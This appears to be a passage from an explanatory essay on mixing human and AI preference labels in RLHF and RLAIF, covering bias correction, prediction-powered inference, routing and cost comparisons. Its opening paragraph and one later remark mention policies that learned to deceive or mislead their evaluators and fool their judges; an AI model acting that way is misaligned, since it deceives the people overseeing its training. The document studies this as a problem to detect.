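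The remaining check is for people to read the policy's answers. Liu and colleagues discovered the deception this way, and it would have been obvious to anyone who had asked for an essay and received a refusal. Reading a hundred answers at each checkpoint costs very little compared with the training. It works less well against errors like those in Zhou's experiment, where the reader has to redo the arithmetic. Zhou also cites earlier work in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators too.

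## Whether human and AI feedback work better together

AI feedback was first used alongside human feedback. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers used human labels to make an assistant helpful and only AI labels to make it harmless. They wanted to be able to change the objective without collecting new human labels, to write the standard for harmlessness in a form people could read, and to avoid the evasive answers an earlier assistant had given.

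Anthropic divided the labeling by subject, so people and the model judged different pairs. The experiment doesn't show whether this division is a good one. As Lee and colleagues point out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Anthropic did not directly compare human feedback with AI feedback. The assistant had also learned from its own revised answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the labels.

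Lee and colleagues' later results support using AI labels for harmlessness, because those labels produced a more harmless policy than human labels did. The two sources tied on helpfulness, so a model might have done that labeling too. But Lee and colleagues trained a separate policy for each goal, while Anthropic wanted one assistant that met both. The goals can conflict, since an assistant that refuses everything is harmless but useless, and nobody has shown which source of labels trains an assistant that balances them better.

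### One pool of labels

Lee and colleagues also trained a new reward model on a combined set of human and AI labels for the same task. The RLHF policy and the SFT model wrote summaries of random Reddit posts, and PaLM 2 L supplied the AI preferences. The paper is unclear about whether PaLM 2 L labeled these new summaries or the pairs that people had already rated. This matters because new pairs would have added new summaries to the reward model's training data, while a second label on an old pair mostly repeats or contradicts the human one.

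| Comparison | As rated | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI labels, preferred to SFT | 71% | 61% |
| Human labels alone, preferred to SFT | 74% | 67% |
| Human and AI labels, preferred to human labels alone | 48% | 46% |

The uncorrected gap between 71% and 74% is not statistically significant, and Lee and colleagues conclude that raters liked the two policies equally. The length-corrected figures look worse for the mixture, but they are shaky. Human labels alone had a corrected win rate over SFT of 61% in the main comparison with RLAIF and 67% here. That difference is as large as the corrected gap in the table.

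This result covers only one task, one labeler and one way of combining the labels. The experiment also started with about 92,000 human comparisons, and extra labels should matter least when there are already so many. The mixture cost more than the human labels alone, since it included all of them, and Lee and colleagues never directly compared the policy trained on it with one trained only on AI labels. The result suggests that adding AI labels helps little when a developer already has plenty of human ones, but it is very weak evidence about whether they would help a developer who can afford only a thousand human labels.

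Lee and colleagues name two designs that they did not try. One is to train a policy on AI feedback first, then collect human comparisons of that policy's answers and continue with RLHF. People would then spend their time on fairly good answers, and they would see any bad habits the policy had learned from the AI labeler's feedback. This seems to me the more promising of the two, because policies can learn to fool their judges.

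The other is to collect far more AI labels than human ones. In 2023, an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label cost $0.67, so a developer could buy 11 AI labels for the price of one human label. Whether the AI labels are good value depends on how the developer uses them.

### Why a pool keeps the bias

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the more flattering of two equally accurate answers. The true figure is 40%, but the AI labeler picks the flattering answer 60% of the time. The developer has human labels on 400 pairs and AI labels on another 10,000 pairs of the same kind.

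Pooling the labels gives (160 + 6,000)/10,400, or 59%. The 400 human labels barely change the result, and a reward model trained on this pool would learn to reward flattery. More AI labels would only bring the estimate closer to 60%.

The human labels can be much more useful if the developer also runs the labeler on those 400 pairs. People picked the flattering answer in 160 of them and the labeler picked it in 240, so the labeler overstates the preference by 80/400, or 20 percentage points. Subtracting 20 points from the labeler's 60% gives the correct figure, 40%.

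Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labeled sample with predictions on a large unlabeled one to get a more precise estimate, and cites a growing literature that uses it to evaluate AI systems. In general, with $n$ human-labeled pairs and $N$ others, the estimate is

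$$\text{human}_n + \lambda\,(\text{AI}_N - \text{AI}_n)$$

where each term is an average over the pairs in its subscript. The bracket is zero on average, because the same labeler is judging two samples of the same kind of pair. It therefore adds no bias, whatever $\lambda$ is. Setting $\lambda=0$ ignores the AI labels, and setting $\lambda=1$ gives the subtraction above.

How much this improves precision depends on how well the labeler predicts individual human choices. Suppose the labeler and people disagree on 96 of the 400 pairs, with the labeler choosing flattery on 88 of them and people choosing it on 8. They then agree on 76% of the pairs, close to PaLM 2 L's rate of agreement with people on summaries.

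| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human labels | 40% | 2.4 points |
| 10,000 AI labels | 60% | 0.5 points |
| Both, pooled | 59% | 0.5 points |
| Both, corrected with $\lambda=1$ | 40% | 2.3 points |
| Both, corrected with the best $\lambda$ (0.56) | 40% | 2.0 points |

The correction removes the bias but leaves most of the noise. With the best $\lambda$, the AI labels are worth about 195 extra human labels. At Lee and colleagues' prices, those human labels would cost $131 and the AI labels cost $624, so a developer would do better to spend the money on human labels.

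Dividing the same total more sensibly, with about 2.4 AI-labeled pairs for each human-labeled one, makes the corrected mixture's variance about 3% lower than that of human labels alone. If AI labels cost a tenth as much, the best mixture's variance is about 25% lower. So even in a case that suits bias correction well, the value of mixing depends heavily on the price of AI labels and the quality of the labeler. This calculation concerns a single percentage, while a reward model has to learn many things at once.

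### Correcting the training itself

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to DPO. They warn that simply mixing a few human labels into many AI labels does not generally correct the labeler's biases. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{AI}}(\text{large set}) - \big[L_{\text{AI}}(\text{small set}) - L_{\text{human}}(\text{small set})\big]$$

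where the small set has labels from both sources. The bracket measures how much the training loss changes when AI labels stand in for human ones.

The two sets may contain answers from different models, for example if a developer reuses an old human dataset. In that case, Xia and colleagues weight each human-labeled pair by how much more likely its two answers are under the model that produced the large set than under the model that wrote them. If each answer is three times as likely, the pair counts nine times. These weights can become very large for long answers. A 1% difference per token compounds to a factor of about 7 over a 200-token answer, and about 54 over a pair of such answers. Their theory assumes that the weights are bounded.

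They also prove that fewer human labels are needed when the labeler rarely disagrees with people. The part of their error bound that comes from the human labels shrinks with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the disagreement rate. If the bound were exact, a rate of 24% would cut the number of human labels needed to about a quarter. The real saving in the flattery example, which has that rate, was far smaller, so the bound is a guide only to the direction of the effect.

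In their first experiment, Xia and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model to write positive movie reviews. They began with labels they treated as true, reversed 40% at random to imitate a biased labeler, then restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs.

| Training labels | Average sentiment score | Preferred to SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed labels, ordinary DPO | 0.885 | 83.9% |
| Mixed labels, corrected DPO | 0.975 | 93.3% |
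| All true labels, ordinary DPO | 0.988 | 96.1% |

The correction recovers most of the loss, and Xia and colleagues report that it also beat ordinary DPO on summarization. But random reversals only weaken preferences, so this experiment does not test the correction against a labeler that reliably prefers the wrong thing. In the movie task, GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels treated as human, and a sentiment classifier did the scoring.

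The comparison also omits the most obvious baseline, a policy trained only on the 20% of true labels. When preferences are close, a label with a 40% chance of reversal carries about $(1-0.8)^2$, or 4%, as much information as a true one. The noisy 80% of the dataset is then worth about as much as true labels on another 3% of it. Most of the useful information was therefore in the small set, and training without the noisy labels might have worked about as well. The comparison also didn't include a run on the noisy labels alone or match costs.

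### When some bias is worth keeping

An exact correction has some random error because it relies on a small, noisy human sample. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show that no unbiased method of this kind can reduce its variance below a certain floor, however many AI labels it uses. In the flattery example, the floor corresponds to a standard error of 2.0 points, which 10,000 AI labels are enough to reach.

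A developer who tolerates a little bias can get a smaller error. If the labeler overstated the preference for flattery by 1 point instead of 20, the AI labels alone would typically be off by about 1.1 points and the corrected mixture by about 2, so correcting the labeler would make the result worse.

Frankel and colleagues therefore let the training method choose how much to correct. Each training step uses three gradients, which are the directions in which different labels would push the model:

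$$\hat g = a\,g_{\text{human}} + b\,g_{\text{AI, large set}} + (1-a-b)\,g_{\text{AI, small set}}$$

Human labels alone correspond to $a=1$ and $b=0$, and AI labels alone to $a=0$ and $b=1$. Any method with $a=1$ is unbiased. If the labeler's bias is $B$, the step's bias is $(1-a)B$, and with a very large set of AI labels the best choice is

$$a^*=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

Here $S$ is the part of the human labels' variance that the AI labels cannot predict. With the numbers from the flattery example, a bias of 20 points gives $a^*=0.99$, close to full correction. A bias of 2 points gives about 0.5, and 1 point gives 0.2.

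The formula depends on the labeler's bias, which the developer doesn't know. With 400 human labels, the estimate of this bias has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the developer can't reliably tell a bias of 1 point from no bias. Frankel and colleagues adjust $a$ and $b$ throughout training, which lets information accumulate over many steps, but a rare bias that hardly appears in the human-labeled sample will still go undetected.

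They trained models at many fixed settings of $a$ and $b$, including both pure alternatives, at two levels of labeler bias. With an unbiased labeler, their method settled close to AI labels alone. With a biased one, it settled on a mixture, and the best setting was more accurate than both human labels alone and the exact corrections. This is the clearest support so far for the idea that mixing human and AI labels can work better than using either alone. However, the comparison holds the number of labels fixed, not the money spent on them.

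In their largest experiments, Frankel and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and on grade-school mathematics, and they report gains over earlier methods in both. Liu and colleagues note in their statistical survey that UltraFeedback's labels come from models, so the trusted labels in that experiment were presumably not human. Answer keys can supply the trusted labels in mathematics, but there is no equivalent for advice or tone.

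During reinforcement learning, the policy's answers keep changing, and the labeler's bias on them may change too, so Frankel and colleagues' method needs fresh trusted scores at every step. A person can't rate thousands of answers a minute. A reward model trained on human labels can provide the scores instead, but then the correction depends on a model that may become less accurate as the answers change.

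### Sending each comparison to the right rater

A developer can also decide pair by pair who does the labeling. Liu and colleagues describe this as a problem of experimental design, in which the developer picks both the next comparison and the next rater. A common model gives each rater $j$ a reliability $\beta_j$:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

A label carries little information when the preferred response is easy to predict or the rater is unreliable. When the two responses are close, the information in a label is proportional to $\beta_j^2$, where $\beta_j$ is the reliability of rater $j$. If a language model is half as reliable as a person, its label carries a quarter of the information. But its label costs $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a person's, so it still gives almost three times as much information per dollar.

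This calculation treats every rater's errors as random, so it misses consistent biases. If the labeler favors flattering answers, a developer who relied on the calculation would keep buying the cheap labels and be misled by them. Many versions of the method also assume that a rater is equally reliable on every kind of question.

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) used data to find which pairs were worth paying people to label. They collected human and AI labels on about 10,000 pairs and trained a model to predict how good a reward model each division of the labeling would produce. The division predicted to be best gave better reward models than either source alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. This is a fair test of whether a mix can outperform either source, since it includes all-human and all-AI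 labeling, but the budgets were not equal and most of the evidence concerns reward models, not trained policies.

*RLTHF* (2025), from a team at Microsoft, starts by having an AI label every pair. A reward model trained on those labels helps find the ones that are probably wrong, people correct them, and the process repeats. The team reports matching full human annotation on summaries and dialogue with 6–7% of the human effort. At Lee and colleagues' prices, labeling 92,000 pairs this way would cost roughly $9,500, compared with $62,000 for people alone. Even if the result holds up, it doesn't show what a developer would get by spending the same $9,500 on only human or only AI labels.

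*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) divided the work similarly at a much larger scale. People verified some of the preference data, and language models followed their guidance to curate the rest. The project gathered 40 million preference pairs and trained its reward models on 26 million of them. Good results from such a dataset show that the method works, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from the human work rather than the dataset's size.

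People and models can also work on the same judgment. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, wrote critiques of code for human reviewers. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The experiment compared the team with people alone and the model alone, but it tested finding bugs and did not match costs. People may also defer to the model, as with Jain and colleagues' raters.

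Routing and bias correction can conflict. If people see only the pairs on which the labeler is unsure, their labels can't be used to measure its bias on the pairs where it is confident, which may be most of the dataset. The subtraction in the flattery example works because the 400 pairs are a random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* notes that most of this literature makes a similar assumption, although recent extensions allow for selective labeling. A simple precaution is to send people a small random share of the confident cases too, even though this will seem wasteful because the labeler will usually be right about them.

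### Users who notice what a judge misses

Like raters, the users of a chatbot can supply feedback, and they often tell it for free that an answer is wrong. Earlier work found this feedback too noisy to be much use. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the judges used to measure the feedback's usefulness caused much of the problem.

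They took 500 difficult prompts with strong answers and had a model write four flawed versions of each answer, each with a different kind of error, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. This gave 2,000 flawed answers, along with simulated user comments about the errors. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without the comments, and a judge that was given the error checked whether the new answer had fixed it. They repeated the test on 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations.

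| Model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

The comments clearly helped, but when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two versions without being told about the error, it preferred Gemini 3 Flash's version without feedback 37.8% of the time and the version with feedback 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. Some of this is reasonable, since both versions had often fixed the error. But even when only the version with feedback had fixed it, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that version just 54.6% of the time.

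Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that a model judges badly on questions where it fails to improve an answer by itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of answers written by the smaller Qwen model, in which only one answer fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it had needed the feedback.

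Those 15.5 points are a good reason to keep people involved. Human feedback adds most where the model lacks something, but the model is also worse at recognizing improvements there. A developer who uses the judge to decide which user corrections enter the training data will therefore discard some of the most valuable ones. For the same reason, any study that uses a model to grade the results could miss the benefit of mixing human and AI feedback.

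The gap may instead arise because some errors are harder to spot, so a model is more likely both to make them and to miss them when judging. The cause hardly matters to a developer deciding where to direct human attention. A judge that is right 72% of the time is still useful, so the result is a reason to add human feedback while keeping the judge.

The figures from real conversations deserve less trust, because the automatic check of whether an error had been fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors. A model also classified only 47.9% of the real feedback as applying to users in general. For example, when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the feedback applies only to that request.

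The comparison is also only indirect evidence about training on mixed human and AI feedback. It tests whether a comment improves the next version of an answer, and no model is trained on the result. It compares AI revision with and without human help, but doesn't estimate the cost of either or include a purely human alternative.

### Giving every method the same budget

None of these studies compares policies trained on human labels, AI labels and a mixture of the two at equal cost. Without that comparison, a mixture can do better just because it contains more labels, or worse because the developer spent the money badly.

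Lee and colleagues' original comparison was not an equal-cost test either. Their AI labels for summaries trained as good a policy as the human labels did, but the price of those AI labels would have covered only about 8,200 human labels. Unless that few human labels can train almost as good a policy, AI labels alone are the baseline a mixture of the two has to beat on such tasks.

A direct test could give each method $20,000 and the same starting policy. At 2023 prices, this buys about 30,000 human labels or 333,000 AI labels, while an even split buys 15,000 human and 167,000 AI labels. Separate runs should test four ways of combining human and AI feedback: pooling the labels, using human labels to correct the bias in AI labels, sending the doubtful pairs to people, and using AI feedback as a warm-up for RLHF. The test should also try several ways of splitting the money, since the flattery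 example shows how easily a bad split can hide the benefit of combining them. The best split would change if AI labels became cheaper.

People who took no part in the labeling should grade the policies. The tasks should include some where the labeler has a known bias, because human labels have little to correct where the labeler is unbiased. If the corrected mixture beats the pool only on those tasks, developers should first use a few hundred human labels to measure the labeler's bias, and collect more only if they find bias.
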